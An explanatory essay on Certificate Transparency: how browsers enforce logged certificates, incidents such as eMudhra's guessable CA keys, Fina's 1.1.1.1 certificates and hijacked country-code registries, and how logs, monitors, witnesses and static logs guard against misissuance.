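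A website certificate's only use is to prove to a visitor's software that a key belongs to a name. If the software requires SCTs, it rejects a certificate without them, even if the CA's signature is genuine. If a CA keeps a customer's certificate out of the logs, these visitors see an error page instead of the customer's site. An attacker who breaks into a CA and issues an unlogged certificate can't use it to deceive them either. The check runs on the visitor's own device at every new connection, where neither the CA nor the site can interfere with it, so no inspector has to search for unlogged certificates.

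An attacker can still log a forged certificate, which browsers will then accept, and hope to finish before anyone notices. Evasion and openness therefore have quite different results, depending on the software at the other end:

| Certificate | Browser that requires SCTs | Software that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, logged | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Genuine, unlogged | Refuses it | Accepts it |
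| Forged, logged | Accepts it until the browser maker blocks it | Accepts it until an update blocks it |
| Forged, unlogged | Refuses it | Accepts it, and the public has no record of it |

The last column covers many programs. Red Sift's *Certificate transparency visibility gap* points out that CT is not strictly mandatory, because the software making the connection enforces it, and much of that software is not a browser. Mail servers, payment terminals, programming tools and many phone apps also make encrypted connections. Google's page on Certificate Transparency in Chrome discourages app developers from adding the check through outside code libraries, because apps that had copied Chrome's list of logs stopped working when Google updated the list. The page tells them to rely on the enforcement built into Android 16 and later, and to do without the check on earlier versions.

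An AI chip has no equivalent of the browser, so its owner has no such reason to log.

### The eMudhra keys

In October 2026 the system faced about as severe a failure as a CA could commit. eMudhra, an Indian company whose roots all the major browsers trusted, had created eight intermediate CAs whose private keys anyone could guess. Six could sign certificates for websites and two for software publishers. Each key should have been a random number of about 116 digits. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* printed all eight: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

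The arithmetic shows why this was fatal. In the type of cryptography eMudhra used, the private key is a number d and the public key is a point on a curve:

Q = d × G

G is a fixed, public starting point, and multiplying it by the private key d means adding d copies of it together under the curve's rule for addition. Nobody can feasibly work back from the public key Q to d if d has 116 digits. But if d is 4, anyone can compute G, 2G, 3G and 4G and see that 4G matches the public key in the certificate. Mozilla's engineers recovered the private keys by trying the first 256 values. An attacker could have done the same without a break-in like the one at DigiNotar.

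The error dated from 30 April 2025, when eMudhra's staff used their own script to move newly made keys between two brands of secure hardware. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that one line of the script cut each key down to its first byte. Staff then put the public halves of the damaged keys into the certificates. The procedure did not test the keys' strength, and the company passed two audit cycles before a researcher known as Wayne reported the flaw on 17 October 2026. He proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with all eight keys.

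Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on the 20th. The logs held the main evidence about misuse during the seventeen months before that. The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026) reports that Google found no website certificates from the six intermediates in the logs. eMudhra said it had never issued a customer's certificate from any of the eight, so even one entry would have been suspicious.

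For browsers that required SCTs, this is good evidence that no attack took place, because a forger would have needed receipts from at least two logs, and the certificate would normally have become public within a day or so. Without Certificate Transparency, outsiders could not have concluded this. After the DigiNotar break-in, investigators had to estimate the damage from the CA's own servers, which the intruder had controlled.

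The logs could not guarantee browser users' safety, however. Hindustan Times wrote that the browsers escaped because they accept only certificates that appear in the logs, but anyone with the key could have submitted a forged certificate for a bank, collected valid SCTs and used it until somebody noticed. Certificate Transparency only prevented them from doing this secretly. Firefox for Android lacked even that protection until November 2025, more than six months after eMudhra made the keys.

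The empty logs prove very little about attacks outside browsers, because an attack on software that ignores CT would have left no entry. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* quotes an advisory from the researchers, who did not know whether attackers had used the keys against such software. On Apple computers, the command-line tools curl and git kept accepting the certificates after Safari had blocked them, until a later system update. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, listed separate fixes for several programming languages and code libraries. The browsers' logging rules did not cover the two keys for signing software.

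The public had two earlier chances to catch the mistake. In May 2025 eMudhra (2025) admitted in Mozilla's public incident tracker that it had been two days late in disclosing an intermediate certificate made on the same day as the weak keys. In June Mozilla's monitoring service found that six of eMudhra's revocation lists, which tell software which certificates to reject, carried signatures that did not match the published keys. The company fixed the lists and Mozilla closed the case. NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* quotes Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, as saying that eMudhra fixed the lists by signing them again with the weak keys. The signatures then matched, and apparently nobody checked whether the keys were weak. The certificates had been open to inspection for almost a year and a half,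 and the fault took less than a second to find once someone looked for it.

Browser makers then moved from blocking certificates to distrusting the company. Mozilla and Google removed the root that had signed the intermediates, partly to protect software that does not receive browsers' emergency blocks. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. It had first said its other keys were safe, but withdrew that assurance after finding that secret parts of them had passed through a computer's ordinary memory.

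The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced a timestamp cut-off for eMudhra's remaining root. By then the company had decided to leave the international website-certificate business. That business brought in about 1% of its revenue, so distrust cost it far less than it had cost DigiNotar.

### A few companies with the power to decide

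Critics can fairly object that four companies decide which CAs may do business on the web. Google has the most influence. In the Symantec case, it owned the domain, ran some of the logs and imposed the penalty through its own browser. The Chrome policy reserves decisions to Google's "sole discretion", and a CA that loses its place cannot appeal to an independent body.

The usual reply is that the decisions rest on public evidence. Chrome's policy requires CAs to publicly report every incident in Mozilla's tracker, however minor they think it is, and Google uses these reports to judge the case. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 compliance incidents in a year. Rivals, researchers and the accused CA can all read and answer the reports. CAs and browser makers set the basic rules for issuing certificates together in a forum, and Google acknowledges in its policy that no single organisation can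 grant exemptions from those rules.

This reply is strong for the first Symantec findings, because the suspect certificates were in public logs with valid signatures and the other root stores could confirm them without taking Google's word. It is weaker for eMudhra's remaining root, because nobody had shown that its key was weak. The Chrome Root Program acted because the company's answers did not convincingly prove that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the company when so many people's safety is at stake, but outsiders can't verify that Google was right and can only judge whether its decision was reasonable.

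Browser makers can also choose different penalties on the same public evidence. Google and Mozilla chose to let eMudhra's older certificates expire, while Microsoft announced that it would remove all ten of the company's remaining roots from 16 November. Apple set 30 November as the end of trust, according to eMudhra. The browser makers disagree about which CAs to admit, too. In 2025 Microsoft was the only one of them that trusted Fina, a Croatian CA that had issued unauthorised certificates for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare.

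Governments may limit the browsers' discretion further. The security blog Unmitigated Risk warns that eIDAS 2.0, the European Union's revised law on digital identity, could require browsers to accept CAs from an official EU list, which includes Fina. A browser maker could then have to ask a regulator before acting on a CA's failings, even with public proof of them.

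## From 2015: misissued certificates that monitors caught and missed

Browser makers made logging compulsory, which ensured that a forged certificate would leave a public record, but they could not make anyone read it. Google exposed Symantec's test certificates in 2015 because its engineers searched the logs, whereas eMudhra's certificates with guessable keys went unnoticed for seventeen months, though anyone could inspect them. In other cases since then, the first unexpected certificate has gone undiscovered for anywhere from almost no time to a year and a half.

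### Facebook's unexpected certificates

Early in 2016, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates automatically, signed certificates for several fb.com subdomains without a request from Facebook's security team. Facebook had built a monitor to search the logs for its domain names. The company spotted the certificates with this monitor and revoked them immediately, according to The Hacker News' *How Certificate Transparency Monitoring Tool Helped Facebook Early Detect Duplicate SSL Certs* (2016).

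Nobody appears to have been attacking Facebook. The company let outside firms run some of its sites, such as live.fb.com, which The Hacker News says a WordPress hosting service managed. According to *facebook built a tool to detect rogue ssl certificates*, an unsigned web page, the security team didn't know about two certificates for fb.com until the alert, and its investigation traced them to a request by another party. The log entries alone could not have shown whether that party was a contractor or an attacker, because either can get a valid certificate from a reputable CA.

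A monitor can flag a certificate as unexpected only if someone has specified what to expect. An explanatory note from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes two ways to do this. A domain's owner can give the monitor a list of her legitimate certificates or a list of the CAs she allows to issue them. A monitor catches more with the list of certificates, but someone has to update it whenever a contractor sets up a new site. The list of CAs needs little upkeep, but a monitor using it will miss a forged certificate from a CA the owner already uses.

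Facebook later opened a monitoring tool to the public. SecurityWeek's *Facebook Launches Certificate Transparency Monitoring Tool* describes it as a free service that returns information about the certificates for any domain a user enters. The owner of a small site can use such a tool instead of reading the logs, but she still has to recognise which certificates are hers.

### The interception of jabber.ru

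The operators of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service also reachable as xmpp.ru, got no such alert. On 16 October 2023 an administrator connected to the service and got an expired-certificate error, although every certificate on the server was up to date. Somebody between the server and its users was answering connections with a different certificate, which they had not renewed.

The interceptors had obtained certificates from Let's Encrypt, the earliest in April 2023, so the evidence had been in the public logs for about six months. The operators could confirm that the interception had lasted at least 90 days, and suspected that it went back to April.

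*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an analysis published the day the operators went public, says the interception took place at Hetzner and Linode, which hosted the service. Its author thought the German state had probably organised it, alone or with other states, but did not rule out that the companies had voluntarily complied with a wiretapping request.

Control of the network also explains how the interceptors got their certificates. Let's Encrypt commonly checks an applicant by asking her to place a code on her server, which it then fetches over the internet. Whoever controls the traffic to that server can answer in its place, so the interceptors did not need to break into the server or deceive anyone at the CA.

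The users' chat programs had no reason to reject the certificates either. A participant on the Certificate Transparency mailing list pointed out that month that CT would not have alerted users, because the certificates were correctly logged. CT could have alerted the operators in April if they had arranged for someone to compare new log entries with the certificates on their server.

The operators found out because the interceptors made a clerical mistake. It helped that Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, so a long interception required repeated renewals. Each renewal added a log entry and gave the interceptors another chance to make a mistake.

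### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare was far better equipped than a volunteer chat service, since it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates issued for their domains. It still failed to notice that the Croatian CA Fina had issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025.

The address belongs to a DNS resolver, which millions of devices use to turn website names into numerical addresses. A device has to reach the resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate must contain the numerical address itself. Someone impersonating the resolver could see which sites a person looked up and send her to fake ones.

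Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each certificate. Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. Fina had revoked nine before any outsider complained, which suggests that its staff noticed a problem several times and then repeated it.

The certificates would have looked suspicious to anyone who opened them. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the domains listed beside Cloudflare's IP address, such as testssl.finatest.hr, did not exist. Fina explained that its staff had entered the wrong IP address while testing their system, and that the certificates had been published in the logs as a result. Cloudflare objected that Fina's mistake was using its real signing keys on an address that belonged to somebody else, not publishing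 the certificates.

A post on the discussion site Hacker News drew attention to the certificates on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Outsiders then sent Cloudflare two reports through its programme for security researchers, on 2 September and early on 3 September, but the staff who sorted them misjudged both. Cloudflare's engineers reacted only when a third message reached the public Certificate Transparency mailing list at 10:59 on 3 September. They declared an incident 69 minutes later, more than two days after the Hacker News post.

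Cloudflare wrote that it had failed three times:

- Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- Its alerts were not filtered well enough, and the company had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

The company promised to extend its alerts to the missing domains, change how it sorts outside reports, and build a better search tool for its own log data, including certificates for IP addresses. During the incident, its staff had relied on crt.sh, a free search site run by the CA Sectigo.

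Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had used the certificates in an attack. An attacker would have needed a private key from Fina, control of the traffic between the victim and Cloudflare, and a victim whose software trusted Fina, as Windows did by default. Fina said that it had kept the keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare checked old internet routing records and found no evidence that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. However, it cannot reliably detect interception close to the victim.

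The discovery also depended on luck, because most programs that make encrypted DNS connections do not require SCTs. Fina's certificates would have worked in them even if they had never been logged. Cloudflare said it was working to extend logging requirements to such programs, and it urged root store operators to require logging from every CA.

### Three hijacked registries

In September 2026 attackers obtained certificates for Google's domains without compromising Google or a CA. They broke into the companies that ran the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). A registry keeps the directory that points each name under a country's ending to the servers responsible for it. The attackers changed the entries for Google's names and then applied for certificates. When the CA looked up a name to check that the applicant controlled it, the altered directory led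 the CA to the attackers, who could then pass the check.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, used log entries to date the certificates. The .gh certificates appeared on 22 September, the .sl ones on the 25th and the .as ones on the 27th. Let's Encrypt issued eleven for Google and YouTube domains, and another CA, ZeroSSL, issued one. The CAs had revoked all twelve by 1 October.

The total could be higher. Akamai attributes the figure of at least twelve to Google, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* reports that Google gave no number. The Hacker News took the figure from the logs, where anyone can check it.

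Google disclosed the attacks on 6 October. It had learned of them the week before, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026). It is not publicly known how Google noticed the first certificate. Its own monitoring may have flagged it, or somebody may have reported the hijack. The dates imply that the earliest certificate existed for several days, at most nine, before Google reacted.

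After dealing with the certificates for its own services, Google searched the logs and found others that appeared to come from the same attacks. TechRadar's *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* quotes Google describing the victims as "several leading global brands and widely used online services". Google blocked those certificates in Chrome and contacted the organisations where it could.

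Throughout those days, browsers that required SCTs would have accepted the certificates, because the CAs had logged them properly. Google said it had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong. The logs don't show how many people the attackers deceived, because an entry records that a certificate exists but not who has encountered it. Investigators could estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims only because browsers had sent status requests to the CA.

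Similar registry attacks had happened before. In *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, Cater (2017) told a Mozilla mailing list on 4 November 2017 about a batch of certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued three days earlier under .tg, Togo's top-level domain, including one for google.tg. Cater found them because Mozilla had already added them to its list of blocked certificates, with a note about "registry problems". *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*, a later entry by wthayer in Mozilla's bug tracker, records another certificate for google.tg after what looked like a second compromise of the same registry.

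The table gives the delay in each case, measured from when the first certificate was issued, because CAs normally log certificates when they issue them.

| Certificates | First issued | Time before discovery | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomains of fb.com | Early 2016 | Almost none | Facebook's own monitor |
| google.tg and other .tg names | 1 November 2017 | Three days at most | Not clear; Mozilla had blocked them by 4 November |
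| jabber.ru | April 2023 | About six months | An administrator saw an expiry error |
| 1.1.1.1 | 18 February 2024 | More than eighteen months | A post on Hacker News |
| Google and YouTube names under .gh, .sl and .as | 22 September 2026 | Nine days at most | Not clear; Google then found other victims in the logs |

The short delays all involve Google or Facebook domains, which large security teams watch. The table includes only cases that became public, so it can't show how long a forged certificate for a small company's site might go undiscovered.

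### Incomplete search results

Most domain owners rely on a third-party monitor such as crt.sh, so they can notice a forged certificate only if the monitor returns it. They could in principle read the logs themselves, but researchers in China and the United States found in 2019 that this was impractical for ordinary owners. Even the smallest set of logs they would have to follow was growing by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

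The same researchers tested how far owners could trust five such monitors by comparing the certificates each returned for 6,000 websites, selected from a list of the million most popular. The comparison covered about 3 million certificates. None of the monitors could be relied on to return every certificate for a domain. For some domains, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

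A domain owner can't tell whether a monitor's list of her certificates is complete. Inclusion proofs don't help, because she can't request one for a certificate she doesn't know about. Treitz's accountability analysis and the browsers' rules deal far more with CAs and log operators than with monitors, which need no approval to offer a search page.

In a 2024 follow-up study, some of the same researchers proposed a way to check the monitors. They built a program called a watcher, which sends the same query to several monitors and compares the answers. If one monitor returns a certificate for bank.example and another does not, the second has probably missed it. In a 52-day trial with six monitors and about 6,000 domains, the watcher collected 8.26 million certificates and revealed 14 potential faults in how the monitors were designed or built.

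The method can't reveal a certificate that all the monitors missed, so there may have been more faults. A monitor with complete search results can also fail to send an alert. Cloudflare had the Fina certificates in its data but sent no warning because its alerts didn't cover IP addresses.

### Knowing which entries are wrong

Google had complete access to the logs but still had trouble identifying the other victims of the registry hijacks, and it warned that it could not guarantee it had found every affected domain. A forged certificate from Let's Encrypt looks the same as a genuine one, and Google did not have other companies' records of what they had ordered. An outsider can look for circumstantial signs, such as certificates for several famous names under one country's top-level domain issued on the day of a known hijack, but has to ask the domain's owner to be sure.

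*Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* describes the same difficulty after an earlier wave of attacks on domain records. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to protect their systems. But each organisation had to find out for itself whether it was a victim, relying on its own diligence and knowledge of its sites. The researchers tried to identify victims from outside by combining four years of data from certificate logs, records of past domain lookups and other sources. They suggest that few people had investigated these attacks because they are hard for outsiders to audit and can be over quickly.

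Owners don't always know the answer either. Facebook's security team had to investigate before it could explain its own company's certificates. Large companies also own many domains they barely use, often bought to keep others from taking them. After the hijacks, Google advised monitoring all of them, including parked and regional ones. A company that watched only its main site would have missed a forged certificate for its name under .sl.

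Attackers looking for new websites can use the logs more easily than domain owners can. They can act on every entry automatically, without judging whether the certificate is genuine, while the owner of a large company's domains must find the one bad certificate among thousands of good ones. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) describes a honeypot experiment in which researchers obtained certificates for decoy names and watched for visitors. Scanners searching for targets arrived within minutes of issuance.

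### From an alert to a blocked certificate

A correct alert has no effect until it reaches someone with the time and authority to act. Cloudflare lost more than a day because the people who received the first direct report did not recognise its importance. More alerts might not have helped, since the company had left some off because of their volume. Checking log entries against a list of expected certificates, updated by the same software that orders them, would filter out most of the routine ones before a person had to look.

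The owner then needs to make the certificate stop working, and few owners can do this themselves. Because Google makes Chrome, it could block the registry hijackers' certificates there through CRLSets, lists of revoked certificates that the browser downloads in the background. For people using other software, Google had to ask the CAs to revoke the certificates, and it warned that its measures in Chrome did not reliably protect those users.

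Cloudflare had no browser of its own, so it depended on others to block or revoke the certificates. It notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September 2025. Just over nine hours later, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates. Fina took about eighteen hours to revoke them and did not reply until several hours after that. Cloudflare warned that revocation does not reach every device at once, and advised companies to check whether they needed to block the certificates on their own machines.

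Revoking the certificate may also not be enough if the attacker can get another. CAs may reuse the result of an earlier domain check for a limited time, so an attacker who passed the check during a hijack could order new certificates after the owner had recovered the domain.

Google recommends that domain owners publish a strict CAA record, which lists the CAs they permit and the customer account that may order certificates. This would not stop an attacker during a registry hijack, because the attacker can change the record. But as Infosecurity Magazine explains, restoring the record afterwards prevents the attacker from using the earlier domain check to get new certificates. At jabber.ru, such a record might have prevented the forged certificates if the interceptors controlled only the traffic to the server and could not change the domain's records.

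Google also wants to shorten the life of certificates and the period in which CAs may reuse a check. This would limit the damage from an unnoticed forgery, but it would also put more certificates in the logs, so monitors would have more routine entries to process.

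## From 2016: failing logs and checks on the log operators

Google could search for the other victims of the 2026 registry hijacks because the logs contained the certificates that browsers had accepted. A log operator who wanted to help the attackers might have hidden those entries. Monitors, which recompute each log's root hash, are the main safeguard against this. Google also tests the logs that Chrome recognises, using a program that checks whether each log is reachable, publishes what it has accepted and only adds entries (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Chrome's engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours.

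These tests work well for finding faults in a log run by an honest operator. But submitting test certificates and checking that they appear in the log proves little about a dishonest operator, as Hardenize points out, because the operator can publish every test certificate and hide only the forged certificate.

### Two histories of one log

Suppose a log has a million entries and its operator is helping an attacker who holds a forged certificate for bank.example. Suppose also that browsers ask for inclusion proofs, as CT's designers first intended. A split-view attack would then go as follows:

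1. The operator makes a second copy of the tree.
2. He adds the forged certificate to the first copy and a harmless one to the second, so that both have 1,000,001 entries but different roots.
3. He signs a tree head for each.
4. The victim's browser receives the first tree head and a valid proof that the forged certificate is in the log.
5. The bank's monitor receives the second tree head, downloads the second copy, finds that the roots match and sees no certificate for bank.example.
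6. The operator keeps extending both copies and gives each reader consistency proofs from the copy that reader already knows.

Every check succeeds, but anyone who obtains both tree heads can prove the fraud, because the heads give different roots for the same number of entries. To avoid detection, the operator has to keep the two groups of readers from ever comparing tree heads.

A dishonest log operator doesn't need to show different trees to different users to deceive today's browsers, because he can sign an SCT and never add the certificate to the log. Kong, James and colleagues (2026) call this an omission attack in *CTng*. Comparing tree heads would not expose it, because the certificate is missing from every copy of the tree.

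### Gossip, second receipts and spot checks

The original remedy for split views was for readers to exchange tree heads, which is known as gossip. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that gossip failed because browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other. The IETF worked on a complicated proposal and abandoned it, and apparently no browser ever implemented gossip. Gossip is much easier for monitors, which are few and already connect to every log, but they can't report a tree head that only a victim has received.

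Chrome relies instead on several operators. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires each certificate to have two or three SCTs, depending on its lifetime, with at least two from different operators. Firefox's later rule requires the same. Until April 2022, Chrome required one SCT to come from a Google log, so Google was promising its own users that each certificate would become public.

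The CA chooses the logs, which weakens the rule. An attacker who controls a CA can pick the two least trustworthy operators on the list. Each new operator makes the system more resilient to breakdowns but also gives a dishonest CA more pairs to choose from, 15 with six operators and 28 with eight.

Chrome began auditing SCTs in March 2021, and Google later dropped its requirement to use one of its own logs. The browser picks a small sample of connections and checks whether Google has a record of the certificates' SCTs. Under Chrome's default Safe Browsing protection, it sends a query that matches many SCTs at once, so that Google can't tell which site the user visited. It uploads the certificate and the site's name only if Google has no record of an SCT that should be public by then. For users who choose enhanced protection, Chrome sends the samples directly. It doesn't audit connections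 for users who have turned Safe Browsing off.

Thompson (2024) reports in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 and that the audits had found unlogged certificates, most recently when a log called Sabre 2025h1 missed its merge deadline. Sampling at this rate is more likely to catch a large attack than a small one. DigiNotar's server answered 654,313 status requests about the forged Google certificate. If that many connections subject to auditing had used an unlogged forgery, Chrome would have sampled about 65 of them. A forgery used for 100 connections to one dissident's computer would have about a 1% chance of being sampled at least once. An attacker who controls the dissident's network might also block Chrome's report to Google.

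Educated Guesswork adds that the audits detect a hidden certificate only after the browser has accepted it, and only if people trust Google to run them. The blog also argues that the logs could drop their Merkle trees and just sign and publish certificates, since browsers take the operators' word anyway. That would be simpler and would change little for the browser when it connects to a site. But monitors would lose their means of proving that an operator had altered an old entry, which they have needed in the past.

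### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that co-signs tree heads. It remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old. It doesn't need to store the log or understand its entries. An honest witness will never sign both tree heads in a split view. If browsers required signatures from more than half of a fixed set of witnesses, any two majorities would share at least one member, so an operator could get both tree heads accepted only if a shared witness cheated.

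Kong and colleagues built a prototype in which monitors check the logs together and jointly sign what they find, and browsers fetch the result from any one of them. With 32 monitors, the prototype tolerated eight dishonest ones and could process certificates faster than the world's CAs now issue them. It also catches omissions, because a browser can confirm that a certificate is in the log before accepting it. Certificate Transparency doesn't yet work this way, and adopting the design would require browser makers, monitors and CAs to change software that already works.

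In *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, Sachde (2024) proposes that a cloud provider release the log's signing key only if the hardware attests that the operator's machine is running a published version of the log software. To cheat, the operator would need help from the cloud provider and the processor's maker. Sachde concedes that this leaves a gap if the operator controls the database. The operator could submit a certificate, collect the SCT and then restore an older copy of the data, all while the attested software ran correctly.

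### A flipped bit and other failures

On 30 June 2021 Andrew Ayer's monitor reported that the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, did not produce the root hash that the operator had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The operator said one bit had shifted before signing, so Ayer computed the correct hash of the entry and tried flipping the hash's bits one at a time. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave the hash in the tree. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) attributes the error to faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

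Nobody could repair the log. To match the wrong hash, the operator would have had to find a different certificate that produced it, which is infeasible. If he had signed a corrected root for the same number of entries, he would have created two contradictory tree heads, which is the evidence that proves a split view. Outsiders can't distinguish an error caused by a stray particle from deliberate falsification. According to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, an earlier notice, Chrome treats nearly every log incident as if it were deliberate.

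Yeti's failure broke no websites. Chrome and Apple require at least one SCT from a log they still accept, but a certificate's other SCTs may come from logs that failed after signing them. The same rule protected sites in May 2020, when DigiCert withdrew its CT2 log after the log's private key was compromised. An attacker with the key could have forged one SCT, but would still have needed a second from a working log, which would have made the certificate public.

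Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue.

| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate never added despite a signed SCT | 6 | 6 |
| Merge deadline missed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Contradictory or incorrect tree head | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry inconsistent with the tree | 1 | 1 |
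| Private key compromised | 1 | 1 |

Ayer doesn't attribute any of these failures to a cheating operator. He blames storage systems for six and the practice of signing first and adding later for another six, and he suspects that practice in four unexplained cases. Cosmic rays caused two others. A deliberate omission could pass for another software fault in this record, which is a good reason to punish both alike.

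Chrome requires each part of a log's service to be available at least 99% of the time, averaged over 90 days, which allows 21.6 hours offline. An old-style log must also add every certificate within 24 hours. These limits can conflict when certificates arrive faster than the software can add them. The operator can refuse new ones to meet the 24-hour deadline, but the refusals may count against the log's uptime. Cloudflare had a prolonged outage in November 2023, when the data center that housed its logs lost all power.

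In 2025 Cloudflare counted only five log operators besides itself and warned that losing one or two logs could destabilise the system. Acer listed eight operators in October 2025. The newcomers, Geomys and IPng Networks, were much smaller organisations than Google or Cloudflare. A cheaper kind of log had made it practical for them to join.

### Logs made of plain files

An old-style log lets readers request any range of entries or a proof about any certificate, and its server computes each answer from a database. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures a year. Each log covering six months of certificates took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded the database, and limiting their download speed delayed the discovery of bad certificates.

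Filippo Valsorda, an independent cryptographer, suggested a different design in 2023. Let's Encrypt announced Sunlight, software that implements it, in May 2024. A log with this design, called a static log, stores its entries and hashes in files of 256 items each, called tiles. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web storage can serve it and copies can be stored in many places online. Readers fetch the tiles they need and compute the proofs themselves.

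The second change is that the server returns an SCT only after adding the entry to the tree. It holds each submission, usually for about a second, while it gathers a batch to add. Each SCT states the entry's position in the log. An honest operator can no longer promise to add a certificate and then lose it, and a forged certificate can work unseen for only moments, rather than a day or more. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* caps the merge delay of a static log at one minute. A dishonest operator can still run altered software that signs an SCT without adding anything, and the browser will not detect this.

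Geomys's static log, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Valsorda, quoted by Feisty Duck. Tuscolo and Let's Encrypt's logs don't carry the same load, so their costs are only loosely comparable. MerkleMap, a company that searches the logs, disputes the saving in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price and that the whole service under the old design should cost no more than $200,000, which is still about twenty times the cost of Tuscolo.

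As McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, Let's Encrypt made its old-style Oak logs read-only in December 2025. By June 2026, it ran only static logs. Other operators have moved more slowly. Google's old-style Argon and Xenon logs were still accepting new certificates in May 2026, and only about half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 are static. Chrome at first required one SCT from an old-style log in case the new software failed. Writing for the Chrome team in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping this requirement, and the current policy doesn't include it.

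### Certificates that start in a log

Merkle Tree Certificates would make logging a certificate part of issuing it. The immediate reason is signature size. Browser makers want signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, but one such type, ML-DSA-44, takes 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for the type common today. A certificate with the CA's signature and two SCTs carries three signatures, so their combined size would grow from 192 bytes to 7,260.

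Under the new scheme, the CA keeps a log of everything it issues. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes how the CA first logs an entry with the website's name and a hash of its public key, then signs a checkpoint that covers the whole batch of entries. The CA sends the checkpoint to witnesses and to mirrors, which hold complete copies of the log, and both add their signatures. The certificate consists of the entry, its inclusion proof and those signatures. A browser that has already received a recent checkpoint through its updates needs only the proof.

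Google and Cloudflare have been testing the scheme on real connections, with an ordinary certificate backing up each new one. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules a second phase with established log operators for early 2027, and a separate root store for other CAs for the third quarter. Google claims that nobody will be able to issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree.

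The entry must be in a tree, but whether that tree is public depends on who has to co-sign it. A CA could keep a private branch for a victim unless browsers required a signature from a mirror or witness that would refuse to sign that branch. DeBlasio lists several possible policies, from requiring the signatures of two outside mirrors to requiring only Chrome's. The trial had no outside mirrors or witnesses. Google's servers checked the log and passed the checkpoints to browsers. A permanent system built this way would be efficient, but it would rely on Google alone to prevent a split view.

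### Apps with a copied log list

Every program that checks SCTs needs a current list of acceptable logs, because operators continually replace their logs. Most logs accept only certificates that expire within a set six-month period, and the operator can close the log once that period ends. Chrome receives a new list every day and stops enforcing CT if its list is more than 70 days old. A browser with an outdated list is then less protected, but it can still open websites that use newer logs.

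The apps that stopped working when Google updated its list had relied on code libraries that downloaded the list without permission. In *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (January 2026), DeBlasio announced that Google would serve such apps a frozen list. Google would also add two "mimics", public keys listed as if they belonged to logs, whose private keys Google has published. A developer who can't update an app can use those private keys to make SCTs that the app will accept. An attacker can do the same, so for those apps, passing the check no longer proves that a certificate was logged.

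Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* sets out deliberate interruptions from July to November 2026, of at most four hours each, to warn developers whom Google could not contact. In June one developer asked for an exemption on behalf of "millions of legacy clients". DeBlasio replied, in the exchange under 方一格's *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (2026), that Google could not grant delays to individual developers, especially when their own claims were its only evidence of the effect on users. He added that two of the three log identifiers in the request were not valid.

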